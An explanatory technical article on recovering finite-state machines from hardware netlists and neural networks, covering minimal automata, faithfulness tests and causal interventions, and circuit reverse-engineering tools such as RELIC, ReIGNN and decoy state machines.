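# Recovering finite-state machines from circuits, recurrent networks and transformers

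## Finite-state machines, and what makes one a faithful description

A finite-state machine, or automaton, is a mathematical model of a system that is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. Traffic lights, vending machines and the control units of processors all fit the model. Engineers usually start with such a machine and build something that behaves like it. Recovering a machine means working backward from the finished system. Hardware analysts do this with chips whose design files they lack, and machine-learning researchers try it with neural networks, whose states nobody specified. In both fields, it is easy to produce a machine that matches the system in the cases checked, but much harder to show that it describes how the system works.

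In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott recommended the finite-state machine as a better approximation to a real computer than the Turing machine, which may need an amount of tape that nobody can bound in advance. They wrote that a real computer might have billions of states, but that the theory only requires the number to be finite. A neural network running on an ordinary computer is already a finite-state machine in this sense, since even a vector of 100 numbers stored at 32 bits each has a finite number of possible values, 2^3200. A description with that many states isn't useful, so people who recover machines look for one with far fewer states, perhaps three or thirty, that describes the same system.

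### The parts of a machine

Brunner (2024), in *New Perspectives on Sequential Reverse Engineering and Obfuscation*, a thesis on recovering state machines from chips, writes a machine as six parts. With the symbols changed slightly, they are:

- S, a finite set of states
- s₀, the start state, one of the members of S
- I, a finite set of inputs
- O, a finite set of outputs
- δ, the transition function, which takes a state and an input and returns the next state
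- λ, the output function

The definition does not specify the inputs to λ. In a Moore machine, λ depends only on the current state, λ: S → O. In a Mealy machine, it depends on both the current state and the current input, λ: S × I → O. The names come from two papers of the 1950s, Edward Moore's on experiments with sequential machines and George Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, which offered formal procedures for a design task that engineers had handled by intuition. A Mealy machine's output can respond to an input immediately, while a Moore machine's output has to wait for the state to change. Any Moore machine can be written as a Mealy machine whose λ ignores the input. Converting a Mealy machine to a Moore machine can require extra states and delays the output by a step.

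A state-transition graph represents the machine with one node per state and one labelled arrow per transition. A table holds the same information in rows.

Rabin and Scott used a simpler machine, the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a subset F of accepting states instead of a general output function. A DFA accepts a string if it ends in a state in F after reading it, and the strings it accepts form its language. It is therefore a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject. We extend δ from single symbols to strings by setting δ(s, ε) = s for the empty string ε, and δ(s, wa) = δ(δ(s, w), a) for a string w followed by a symbol a. Everything here is deterministic. Processes whose state an observer can know only as a probability distribution, called the belief state, need different tools and come later.

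The running example is a DFA that accepts the binary strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. Its three states are the possible remainders.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | no |

On the string 1101, the machine goes through states 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 and accepts. It also accepts the empty string, which has no 1s. The result depends on how many 1s the string contains, not on its value as a binary number, so the machine rejects 11, which is three in binary but contains only two 1s. A Mealy version with the same three states would put the answers on the arrows, with "yes" on reading 1 in state 2 or 0 in state 0, and "no" on the other four transitions.

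### When two histories share a state

The machine could use more than three states, for example to count modulo 6 or record the whole string, and still give the right answers. The Myhill–Nerode theorem establishes how much of the past a machine has to retain.

Take two strings x and y, two possible histories. They are equivalent if no continuation tells them apart, meaning that for every string z, the language contains xz exactly when it contains yz. This relation sorts all strings into classes. The theorem, in the form that Rabin and Scott credit to Anil Nerode, holds that some finite automaton accepts the language if and only if the number of classes is finite. A corollary adds that this number is the smallest number of states any such automaton can have. (John Myhill's version also allows text in front of the history. It can produce many more classes, which is why the forward-looking version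 gives the economical machine.)

In the example, the histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent, because the continuation 1 turns them into 11, which the machine rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The empty continuation separates both from the empty string, the only one of the three that the machine accepts. So there are at least three classes. There are no more than three, because two histories with the same remainder still have equal remainders after the same continuation. The state depends only on this remainder, not on the string's order or length, so 0001 and 1111 share a state.

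The classes can serve as the states. The start state is the class of the empty string, and reading a symbol a in the class of x leads to the class of xa. This rule is unambiguous because equivalent strings stay equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both.

The construction also explains why the minimal machine is unique. If two strings take a correct DFA to the same state, adding the same continuation to both leads to the same final state, so the strings are equivalent. All strings that reach a given state therefore belong to a single class. A DFA with as many states as there are classes has exactly one state for each, which fixes its transitions: the symbol a must lead from the class of x to the class of xa. Two minimal machines can differ only in the names of their states. The modulo-6 counter, accepting at 0 and 3, is correct but has more states than it needs. Merging 0 with 3,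 1 with 4 and 2 with 5 gives the three-state machine.

Some languages have no finite-state machine that recognizes them. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings with some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. Appending a 1 and n 0s to a string of n 0s gives a string in the set, but appending them to any other number of 0s does not. Each n therefore needs its own class, so there are infinitely many classes.

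The theorem gives researchers a single machine to compare a system against. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, compared trained networks with the minimal DFA of each language because infinitely many automata accept any given language but only one is minimal. But the minimal machine depends only on the language, not on the system that processes it. If a chip contains a modulo-6 counter, the three-state machine predicts all the chip's answers but leaves out a distinction that is physically there.

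### What carries over from one step to the next

Comparing a finite-state machine with a system requires matching the machine's state to something in the system. Circuits, recurrent networks and transformers differ a good deal in what can correspond to that state.

A netlist lists a circuit's gates and flip-flops and the wires between them, without names or module boundaries. Each flip-flop stores one bit and takes a new value at every clock tick. In Brunner's account of state machines in hardware, a group of flip-flops called the state register encodes the current state. A block of gates called the next-state logic computes the register's next value from its current value and the inputs, so a feedback path runs from the register's output through these gates and back to its input. Other gates compute the outputs. The flip-flops hold all the bits that carry over from one tick to the next,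 but some of them hold data and are not part of the control machine.

A recurrent neural network has one hidden state, a vector of real numbers, which it updates for each input symbol using the old vector and the symbol. Michalenko and colleagues write such a network in the same five parts as a DFA, with a set of hidden vectors in place of the DFA's states, a transition function, a starting vector and a set of accepting vectors. The important difference, they note, is that the network's state space is continuous and has distances in it. A hidden vector can therefore change slightly, whereas a DFA has no states between state 1 and state 2.

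A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no single register. It computes a vector for every position in the text at every layer, and its attention mechanism lets each position take a weighted average of information from earlier ones. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) uses the term "global attention" for the version in which a position can draw on every position before it. When a new symbol arrives, the transformer keeps the stored activations for all earlier positions unchanged and adds one entry for the new symbol. It could keep a running remainder in each new entry. It could also look back over the whole string at the end and estimate the share of 1s in one go, without passing through anything like states 0, 1 and 2.

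### The homomorphism condition

Write h for whatever the system carries, F for its update, and x for the next input. Let φ be a state map, a function that assigns each concrete configuration h to a state of the proposed machine. The homomorphism condition is

φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x).

To get the machine's next state from the system's present configuration, one can either run the system for one step and translate the result into a machine state, or translate the present configuration first and then run the machine for one step. The condition requires both methods to give the same state for every configuration and input in question.

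The modulo-6 counter meets this condition with φ(k) = k mod 3, and so does a counter that never wraps around, even though it has infinitely many configurations. A modulo-4 counter with the same map does not. When it reads a 1 in configuration 3, it returns to configuration 0. Both configurations map to state 0, but the machine moves from state 0 to state 1 when it reads a 1. The counter's other seven combinations of configuration and input meet the condition, but the description is faithful only if all eight do.

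A map can also get every answer right and still fail to give a faithful description. Suppose φ sorts configurations only into "accept" and "reject". Remainders 1 and 2 then share a state, and reading a 1 from that state sometimes leads to acceptance and sometimes doesn't, so no deterministic transition rule can describe it.

Besides satisfying the equation, φ must send the system's starting configuration to s₀, and the system's output at h must equal λ(φ(h)). The equation alone would allow a φ that gives every remainder as one too high. Such a φ still commutes with the updates, since adding 1 works the same way all round the cycle, but it gives the wrong starting state and predicts the wrong outputs. Together, the three conditions guarantee that agreement at one step carries over to the next, so the machine tracks the system along strings of any length.

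The homomorphism condition rarely holds exactly for trained networks, so researchers measure how often it holds. Michalenko and colleagues used two scores, decoding accuracy and transitional accuracy. Decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the state decoded from the network equals the state of the DFA running on the same string. Transitional accuracy is the share of steps at which applying the DFA's rule to the decoded state gives the state decoded one step later. Apart from the merging of states that their definition also allows, transitional accuracy is the homomorphism condition averaged over a dataset. They point out that a decoder can have high decoding accuracy even when it fails to preserve transitions.

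### Outputs, updates and use

"This network implements the modulo-3 machine" can mean at least three things.

Faithfulness can mean that the machine and the system give the same answer on every string. For an extracted machine, the relevant score is fidelity, which measures its agreement with the network it came from, including on the network's mistakes. If a network miscounts on long strings, a faithful machine gives the same wrong answers, and a machine that gets those strings right describes the task better than it describes the network.

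Faithfulness can mean update agreement, which is the homomorphism condition together with its two companions. In theory, this requires little more than output agreement, because a suitable φ exists for any deterministic system that answers correctly on every string. To construct it, label each reachable configuration with the Myhill–Nerode class of the strings that lead there. Strings that reach the same configuration have the same future, so each configuration gets only one label, and the labels satisfy the condition. However, φ may do all the computation itself. A tape recorder that only stores the input passes the homomorphism test if φ can count the 1s on the tape and take the remainder after dividing by 3. This matters for transformers, which keep something rather close to a tape. The usual precaution is to keep φ simple, for instance by using a linear decoder, which takes weighted sums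 of the network's activations. Michalenko and colleagues found no significant gain from nonlinear decoders across roughly 500 languages.

Philosophers met the same problem in a more extreme form. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that a rock does. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can label its states in alternate minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 A and B, and say that it has "run" the sequence ABABABA. Chalmers objects that this labelling reproduces only one trace. To implement the machine, the rock would have to obey every transition in the table, including those that never came up. If the table sends C to D, for example, the rock would have to go from any state labelled C to one labelled D, however it reached the first state. Chalmers then shows that even this condition is easy to meet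 for machines without inputs, because any system containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings satisfies it under some labelling. His eventual remedy was to give automata states with several components and tie the components to separate parts of the physical system.

The strongest reading requires causal use, meaning that the system's later behaviour depends on the variable that φ picks out. For example, a network's hidden vector might contain two separate modulo-3 counters, only one of which feeds the output. A φ that reads the idle counter passes every test of outputs and updates, but overwriting that counter does not change the network's answers. Recording the network's activity without intervening cannot reveal this, because the two counters always agree.

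So researchers intervene. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, extend the two-routes idea to cover deliberate changes. Let L be the low-level system and H the proposed model. Let τ translate complete runs of L into runs of H, and let ω translate each intervention i on L into one on H. Then the model fits if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention in an agreed set. Changing the system, running it and translating the result must give the same thing as making the corresponding change in the model and running that. A common choice is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses the standard names for the two inputs, base and source. With the modulo-3 machine, let the base be 111 and the source be 1. Run the network on the first two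 symbols of the base, replace the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the remainder with its value after the source, and feed in the last 1. The machine predicts a remainder of 2 and a rejection, where the untouched network would accept. If the altered network still accepts, its answer did not depend on that part.

The worry about φ remains even with interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's states can be arbitrarily complex. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the choice of which maps to allow as central to what it means to implement a computation. So a report of causal use has to specify the map as well as the interventions.

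Each of these claims also applies only to a certain set of inputs. The modulo-4 counter agrees with the modulo-3 machine, in outputs and in updates, on every string with at most three 1s, so a test set containing only such strings would not reveal the difference. Interventions are also limited, typically to the values that a variable takes on real inputs. It therefore helps to report where agreement stops. Li and Cotterell trained their transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, and recorded the greatest length up to which each model made no errors.

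For transformers the restriction can be unavoidable. Li and Cotterell study transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits and have no built-in encoding of position. They show that linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what came earlier in a string, can express every language such models recognise. This logic cannot express counting modulo 3, but it can describe any finite set of strings. So for any given length, some transformer of this kind agrees with the modulo-3 machine on every string up to that length, but none agrees with it on all strings.

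## Finding the flip-flops that hold a circuit's state

A chip can contain thousands of flip-flops. Perhaps a dozen hold the state of its control machine, and the netlist doesn't label them. *Hardware Honeypot* (Brunner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides recovering the machine into three steps: find the state flip-flops, find the gates that compute their next values, and work out the transitions. The first step is the hard one, and only heuristics exist for it. Once an analyst has the right flip-flops and the reset state, exact methods can complete the other two steps.

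Suppose a circuit implements the modulo-3 machine with two flip-flops, q₁ and q₀, which encode the remainders 0, 1 and 2 as 00, 01 and 10. An analyst who misses q₁ gets a two-state machine that treats q₁ as an outside input. Remainders 0 and 2 share a state in this machine, and the next state after reading a 1 from there depends on q₁. An analyst who finds both flip-flops but also includes an unrelated 8-bit data register gets a correct machine, but it can have 3 × 256 = 768 states, which makes it almost useless.

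### Cues in the wiring

With x as the input bit, the next-state logic of this circuit is:

- next q₁ = (x AND q₀) OR (NOT x AND q₁)
- next q₀ = (x AND NOT q₁ AND NOT q₀) OR (NOT x AND q₀)

Each flip-flop appears in its own equation, so its output feeds back to its input through gates. This feedback is the oldest cue, which Brunner traces to a patent that McElvain filed in 1998. Many data registers also have this feedback. An accumulator adds to its own value, and a register that holds its contents until an enable signal arrives feeds them back to itself. Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021) say in *ReIGNN* that the feedback test alone has poor accuracy for this reason.

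The test can also miss flip-flops that do hold state. Brunner's example is b11, a benchmark circuit with nine states encoded in four bits. The top bit is 1 only in state 1000, which always moves to 0001. State 0000, which differs from it only in the top bit, also always moves to 0001. The top bit's next value therefore never depends on its present one, so the synthesis software, which turns a designer's source code into gates, removed the direct loop.

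A stricter cue is that state flip-flops should influence one another. In the example, q₁ and q₀ appear in each other's equations. If we draw the netlist as a directed graph, they belong to the same strongly connected component, a set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other. Tarjan's algorithm finds all such components quickly. But in some real designs, all the flip-flops fall into one component, so this cue can't rule out any of them.

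Brunner applied a looser and a stricter test of mutual influence to 22 circuits that each contain a single control machine. In 20 of them, every state flip-flop could reach every other by some path, which satisfies the looser test. In only 11 could they do so through gates alone, without passing through another flip-flop. Of the two circuits that failed even the looser test, one had a trap state whose bit influenced no other state bit, and the other had a reset state whose bit no other state bit influenced.

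Flip-flops in one state register normally update together, so they should share clock, enable and reset signals. Xu and Pagliarini (2026) point out in *Layout and Dataflow Analysis* that synthesis can disrupt these patterns, for example by giving flip-flops in the same register different clock wires. Researchers therefore tend to sort flip-flops by shared signals first, then rely on other tests.

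The remaining cue is the flip-flops' effect on the rest of the chip. A control machine controls the data path, so its outputs should lead to enable inputs, resets and multiplexer select lines, which determine which of several signals a multiplexer passes on. Shi and colleagues added this test in 2010, discarding candidates that affected no control signal.

### The five-property filter

In 2018, Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues, in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation*, combined all these cues into one filter:

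1. Group the flip-flops that share clock, enable, set and reset signals.
2. Discard flip-flops that lie outside every strongly connected component of more than two nodes, and split any group that spans several components.
3. Discard flip-flops that cannot reach themselves through gates alone.
4. For each flip-flop r, find the set I of flip-flops it influences and the set D of flip-flops it depends on. Discard r if I and D have fewer than two members in common. Also discard any group with only one flip-flop.
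5. Discard a group if none of its outputs has any effect on control signals.

The last two tests also produce scores. For a group of n flip-flops, the influence score is the sum of the sizes of the overlaps between I and D, divided by n², so it equals 1 when every flip-flop influences and depends on every other. The control score is the share of terms that a state bit affects in the simplest Boolean formula for the logic the bit drives. In the modulo-3 circuit, the accept signal is NOT q₁ AND NOT q₀, a single term containing both flip-flops, so the control score is 1.

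To test the filter, Fyrbiak and colleagues protected an AES encryption core with a published scheme. The scheme adds states that a user must pass through with the right key before the real machine starts, and dead ends for wrong keys. The filter returned two candidates after about two minutes on a laptop. The table lists them, along with the results for a SHA-3 hashing core and a UART (a serial interface) protected in the same way.

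| Circuit | Flip-flops | Control score | Influence score | What the group was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES | 32 | 0.971 | 0.625 | Shift register |
| AES | 8 | 0.519 | 0.625 | Control machine (6) and two others |
| SHA-3 | 128 | 0.803 | 0.016 | Data path |
| SHA-3 | 6 | 0.408 | 1.000 | Control machine |
| UART | 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Control machine |
| UART | 16 | 0.500 | 0.445 | Transmitter's machine (2), clock divider, counter |
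| UART | 4 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 4-bit counter |
| UART | 17 | 0.785 | 0.495 | Receiver's machine (3), clock divider, counter |
| UART | 5 | 0.698 | 0.520 | Full/empty logic for the data buffers |

The shift register scored better than the other AES candidate, but Fyrbiak and colleagues rejected it. Each of its 32 flip-flops fed only four gates, which seemed too few for signals controlling a complex data path, and no subset of the flip-flops all depended on one another. A quick manual check confirmed that it was a shift register.

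The filter's detailed report on the group of eight showed six flip-flops that all influenced one another and two that influenced each other, with no mutual influence between the six and the two. This explains the group's score of (6 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 8² = 0.625. Fyrbiak and colleagues set the pair aside because two flip-flops can hold only four states and the protected machine needed many more. The remaining six yielded a state-transition graph that included the original machine. The reasoning is sound, but it relied on knowing that the core had this kind of protection, and an analyst with an unfamiliar chip might well have kept the pair.

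Counters are a more general problem. The 4-bit counter in the UART scored 0.400 and 1.000, and the real control machine in the SHA-3 core scored 0.408 and 1.000, so no sensible cutoff separates them. Fyrbiak and colleagues deal with counters only after computing the transitions, when they can see which flip-flops keep stepping regardless of the input.

### RELIC and the search for flip-flops without a twin

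Data usually moves through a chip in words. If a circuit multiplies 64-bit numbers, the logic behind each bit of the result looks much like the logic behind its neighbours, but each bit of a state register tends to have distinct logic. So one way to find state is to look for flip-flops whose logic doesn't resemble that of any others. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security* (Meade, Jin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool called RELIC based on this idea.

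RELIC first rewrites the netlist with only AND gates, OR gates and inverters, and merges neighbouring gates where possible, so that equivalent logic is more likely to have the same shape. It then compares the logic feeding each pair of flip-flops by a recursive procedure:

1. If the two nodes being compared are of different types, return 0.
2. If the procedure has reached its depth limit, return the smaller number of inputs divided by the larger.
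3. Otherwise, use the same procedure to score every input of one node against every input of the other.
4. Draw a bipartite graph with one node's inputs on each side, and connect each pair whose score reaches a threshold.
5. Find the largest possible set of connections in which no input appears twice, and divide its size by the larger number of inputs.

The result is between 0 and 1. RELIC then counts each flip-flop's close matches and classifies flip-flops with few or none as possible control state.

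The modulo-3 circuit is small enough to score by hand. Scoring starts at the OR gate that feeds each flip-flop, goes one level deep, and skips inverters. The OR gate for q₁ has two AND gates as inputs, each with two inputs. The OR gate for q₀ has one AND gate with three inputs and one with two. A pair of two-input gates scores 1, and a two-input gate paired with the three-input gate scores 2/3.

With a threshold of 0.7, both of q₁'s gates connect only to q₀'s two-input gate. Only one of them can be matched to it, so the score is 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 connects all four pairs, so both gates can be matched and the score rises to 1.

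Now add an ordinary data bit d that loads a new value when the signal e is on:

next d = (e AND in) OR (NOT e AND d)

This has the same shape as the equation for q₁, so the pair scores 1 at either threshold. If the chip contained an 8-bit register like this, q₁ would look like its ninth bit. Searching one level deeper can help. If the register takes its data and enable signals straight from input pins, the comparison reaches a pin where q₁ has a flip-flop, and the score at a threshold of 0.7 drops to 1/2.

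Xu and Pagliarini say the main limitation of RELIC and the methods most similar to it is this dependence on hand-set parameters, especially the search depth. A shallow search can miss useful structure, while a deep one takes longer and brings in irrelevant logic. The best depth may also vary between netlists.

Meade and colleagues tested RELIC on four main designs:

| Design | Gates | Flip-flops | Threshold | Accuracy | Time |
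| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8051 microcontroller | 6,590 | 578 | 0.9 | 89.1% | 10 seconds |
| RS232 serial port | 168 | 59 | 0.8 | 79.6% | 2 seconds |
| 32-bit RSA | 2,139 | 555 | 0.8 | 95.3% | 3 seconds |
| AES-128 | 12,576 | 3,968 | 0.8 | 100.0% | 4 minutes |

Meade and colleagues report that RELIC found all the control flip-flops, so its errors were all false positives. It did worst on the smallest circuit, the RS232 design, where it flagged about a third of the flip-flops although only about a tenth held control state. They think this happened because the design joins two independent modules, and RELIC falsely matched flip-flops from one with flip-flops from the other. Even with an adjusted threshold, about 20% of the flip-flops were false positives.

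Accuracy is a poor measure here because state flip-flops are rare. Labelling every flip-flop in the RS232 design as data would give about 90% accuracy, higher than RELIC's 79.6%, without identifying any state flip-flops.

RELIC-FUN, which Geist and colleagues published in 2020, compares what the logic computes instead of how it is built. As Brunner describes it, two pieces of logic match if some reordering of their inputs makes their outputs agree for every combination of input values. This test distinguishes q₀ from q₁ without a similarity threshold. The function for q₀ gives 1 for three of the eight combinations and the function for q₁ gives 1 for four, so no reordering can make them equal. But q₁ still matches the data bit d, because both take a new value if a signal is on and keep the old one otherwise, and they differ only in their role in the chip.

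Another variant, RELIC-Tarjan, combines similarity with the component test. It picks the flip-flop most likely to hold state and returns the whole strongly connected component around it. On 21 designs, Brunner compared it with fastRELIC, a quicker version of RELIC that also requires feedback. RELIC-Tarjan did better on 11 designs and worse on six, ranked first by missed state flip-flops and then by false alarms. On an AES core with 16 state flip-flops, RELIC-Tarjan chose the wrong component, missed all 16 and returned 720 data flip-flops, while fastRELIC missed nine and raised 17 false alarms. On a memory controller with 66 state flip-flops, RELIC-Tarjan found all 66 but also returned 471 others, while fastRELIC missed 51.

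### Learning what state flip-flops look like

ReIGNN replaces the hand-set similarity thresholds with a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues describe each gate or flip-flop by its type, its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, the types of gates around it, and two measures of how central it is in the circuit. They expected state flip-flops to be more central because control signals travel throughout a design. The network learns from circuits whose source code shows which flip-flops hold state. A final check relabels a flip-flop as data if it has no feedback loop or belongs to no strongly connected component.

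The ReIGNN tests used ten designs, synthesized in four ways for each of two state encodings: one-hot, with one flip-flop per state, and the more compact binary encoding. Each design was left out of the training data when ReIGNN was tested on it. The tests measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of state flip-flops found and the share of data flip-flops correctly labelled. Labelling every flip-flop as data would score 50%. ReIGNN averaged 96.5% overall, 94.7% on the one-hot circuits and 97.9% on the binary ones. On the one-hot circuits, the ReIGNN team's own implementation of RELIC averaged between 68% and 87%, depending on which of three published settings they used.

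The old structural test still improved the results considerably. On a small circuit named fsm, the neural network alone reached 63%, and adding the feedback and component check raised this to 95.3%.

ReIGNN's worst result was 74.57%, on a UART. It found all the UART's state flip-flops but also flagged about half of the data flip-flops, because it classified the counters as state. The final check couldn't correct this, since counters also have feedback and form components. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a counter is a finite-state machine, but they count its flip-flops as data because they don't hold the state of the control logic.

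By that standard, q₁ and q₀ might also be data, because the modulo-3 machine is a counter with x as its enable signal. Whether they are depends on what the designer used the counter for. Brunner likewise defines the correct set as the flip-flops that represent the machine's states in the source code. This is reasonable if the goal is a machine that people can read, but it means that some of these "errors" are disagreements about what the flip-flops are for, which the wiring may not show.

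In *RELIC-GNN*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a network without labels to compress and reconstruct the logic that feeds each flip-flop. They trace this logic back up to six levels, stopping earlier if they reach another flip-flop. They then group flip-flops whose compressed descriptions are nearly equal. They classify the flip-flops in any group with fewer than four members as state, assuming that data paths are at least four bits wide.

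Across 19 designs, each tested with a network trained on the other 18, RELIC-GNN found every state flip-flop. Its average precision, the share of flagged flip-flops that hold state, was 30.49%. In the largest design, only ten of the 113,432 flip-flops held state. RELIC-GNN's precision on that design was 0.58%, so it must have flagged about 1,700 flip-flops, still far fewer than the total. It finished in less than 16 hours, while fastRELIC and ReIGNN produced no result within 24 hours.

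Pan and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 88.37%, but that figure is hard to trust. For the fsm circuit, they report 100% recall and precision, which would mean no errors, but an accuracy of 71.43%.

### A decoy state machine

All these methods rely on the assumption that nobody designed the circuit to defeat them. Brunner and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is false. They added a decoy state machine, or honeypot, with the features used to detect state machines, and altered the real one so that it had fewer of those features, without changing the chip's original function.

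To counter RELIC-Tarjan, they copied each state bit several times, in some cases 31 times, so that the real state flip-flops had look-alikes. They made the decoy by copying the original machine's source code, changing the copy's logic and connecting it to its own outputs. In all six designs tested, the decoy's component had a higher top score than the real machine's, so RELIC-Tarjan would choose the decoy. For some designs they had to try several decoys, which a real designer could also do by running the same tools as the attacker.

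To defeat the five-property filter, Brunner and colleagues redesigned the real machine so that at least one state flip-flop no longer fed back to itself through gates alone. They tested this on four designs in which the filter had originally found every state flip-flop. After the redesign, the filter found seven of eight in one design, three of four in another and none of seven in a third. The fourth design had two machines, and the filter found one of two flip-flops in one and two of three in the other. It found all five of the decoy's flip-flops every time. They had already made the filter's last step more lenient because the original version was too easy to defeat.

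The protection against RELIC-Tarjan increased cell area by 51% on average, and the protection against the filter by 8%. The authors expect these increases to be smaller in large industrial designs, where the control machine takes up a smaller share of the chip.

An analyst who finds seven of the eight flip-flops could add the rest of the component and probably recover the missing one, so this defence is weaker than it sounds. The decoy is harder to deal with. It is a real state machine whose transitions an extracted graph could describe perfectly, but like the idle counter in the earlier neural-network example, it has no effect on the chip's original function. To expose it, an analyst would have to run the circuit and see what the machine controls. Brunner and colleagues assume an attacker who has the netlist and the extraction tools but no specification or realistic inputs to simulate.

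### Whether the published figures can be compared

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and could reproduce key results for only seven, or 4%. Only 31 papers reported public code, data or other materials, and 18 of those had available materials, testable results and tools that ran. Eleven of the 18 failed, mainly because netlists, datasets or scoring tools were missing. Most results in the field are therefore unchecked, but the survey doesn't show that they are wrong.

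Most methods for finding state flip-flops are in this unchecked group. The survey lists no public materials for the original RELIC, fastRELIC, RELIC-FUN or ReIGNN papers, although it lists NetA, a toolkit that includes later versions of RELIC. Researchers therefore often reimplement a competing method to compare it with their own. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues did this for RELIC, and Pan and colleagues did it for fastRELIC and ReIGNN after failing to obtain the originals.

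Both teams ran ReIGNN on an AES core from the same public collection, with almost the same number of flip-flops, but got very different results. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues reported between 9 and 11 false alarms on the one-hot versions. Pan and colleagues reported that it found all 14 state flip-flops with 2.81% precision, which works out to about 480 false alarms. Differences in the cell library, the synthesis or the training data could explain some of the gap, or one of the implementations could be faulty. Outsiders can't tell without the original code and netlists.

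I would therefore give little weight to small differences between the published averages, and would disregard any ranking based on one team's version of another team's tool.

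## Computing the state-transition graph from the circuit's logic

Once the state flip-flops are identified, a program can calculate the next state for any current state and input without running the chip, because the netlist contains every gate that affects the next state. However, the number of input combinations can be enormous, and a poor choice of starting state or surrounding circuitry can fill the graph with states that the chip never enters.

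### Searching from the reset state

The basic method is a breadth-first search. In the version that Fyrbiak and colleagues use, the program does the following:

1. Put the reset state in a queue and on a list of known states.
2. Take the first state from the queue.
3. For every combination of input bits, evaluate the next-state logic and record the transition.
4. If the resulting state is new, add it to the list and the queue.
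5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

In the modulo-3 circuit, x = 1 makes the next q₁ equal to q₀ and the next q₀ equal to (NOT q₁ AND NOT q₀), while x = 0 leaves both bits as they are. The search from 00 goes like this:

| Current state q₁q₀ | Next state if x = 0 | Next state if x = 1 | New state found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 00 | none |

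The queue is empty after six evaluations, and the table is the modulo-3 machine with the remainders written in binary. The two flip-flops can also hold 11, but no input sequence leads there from 00, so the search never visits it. The search finds every state the circuit can enter, because some input sequence leads to that state from the reset state, and when the search processes each state on that path, it adds the next.

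With i input bits, the search evaluates the logic 2^i times for each state it reaches, or |S| × 2^i times in total, where |S| is the number of reachable states. A circuit with n state flip-flops has at most 2^n reachable states, so the search needs at most 2^(n+i) evaluations. Any other flip-flop that feeds the next-state logic counts as an input and doubles the number of evaluations.

Fyrbiak and colleagues ran the search on their protected circuits. The control machine in the AES core had 6 flip-flops and 16 inputs, so the search required 2^22 (about 4.2 million) evaluations, which took about 5 minutes on a laptop. The SHA-3 core's machine had 19 inputs and took about 27 minutes, while the UART's had 8 and took about 2 seconds. At the AES core's rate, a machine with 6 flip-flops and 32 inputs would take more than seven months.

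### The graph of the protected AES core

The protection scheme had added 14 states before the original machine and a cluster of five dead-end states for each original state. Tarjan's algorithm divided all the states in the recovered graph into three strongly connected components: the 14 starting states, the dead-end states and the original machine.

The components are separate because some transitions have no path back. The machine can move from the added starting states into the original ones, and from the original ones into dead ends, but it can't return in either case. The original states can all reach one another, because a control machine normally goes back to its idle state when it finishes a job. So the component that contains the reset state is the added beginning, the component with no way out is the set of dead ends, and the original machine lies between them.

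The graph alone doesn't show which states somebody added. An ordinary controller with a start-up sequence, a working loop and a permanent error state would have a graph of the same shape. Fyrbiak and colleagues could label the components because they knew how the protection scheme worked.

### The fourth state

An analyst who didn't know the reset state of the modulo-3 circuit could evaluate all four values of q₁q₀ instead. The table would then have a row for one state too many, 11, which stays at 11 if x = 0 and moves to 10 if x = 1.

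Minimisation removes the extra state. The procedure starts with two groups, the accepting state {00} and the rejecting states {01, 10, 11}. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. On a 1, state 10 moves to 00, while 01 and 11 both move to 10, so 10 needs its own group. States 01 and 11 remain together because each stays where it is on a 0 and both move to 10 on a 1. Any input sequence is accepted from both states or from neither, so 11 is equivalent to 01 and the minimal machine has three states again.

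That outcome is partly luck. Suppose the circuit computed the next q₀, when x = 1, with a gate that outputs 1 if q₁ and q₀ are equal. This gate gives the same results as the original logic in states 00, 01 and 10. But in state 11, the next state is 11 whatever the input, so the state is a trap that never accepts. Minimisation can't merge it with 01, because 01 can still lead to acceptance. The two circuits behave identically from reset, but only the original gives the right machine when the analyst starts from all four states.

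*Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks* (Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) calls such extras don't-care states and transitions. A designer's source code often leaves some next states unspecified, and the synthesis software fills them in while optimising the circuit. A search from reset leaves these extras out, which is correct for a description of normal operation. Nahiyan and colleagues studied them because an electrical disturbance can put a chip into a state that no input sequence reaches.

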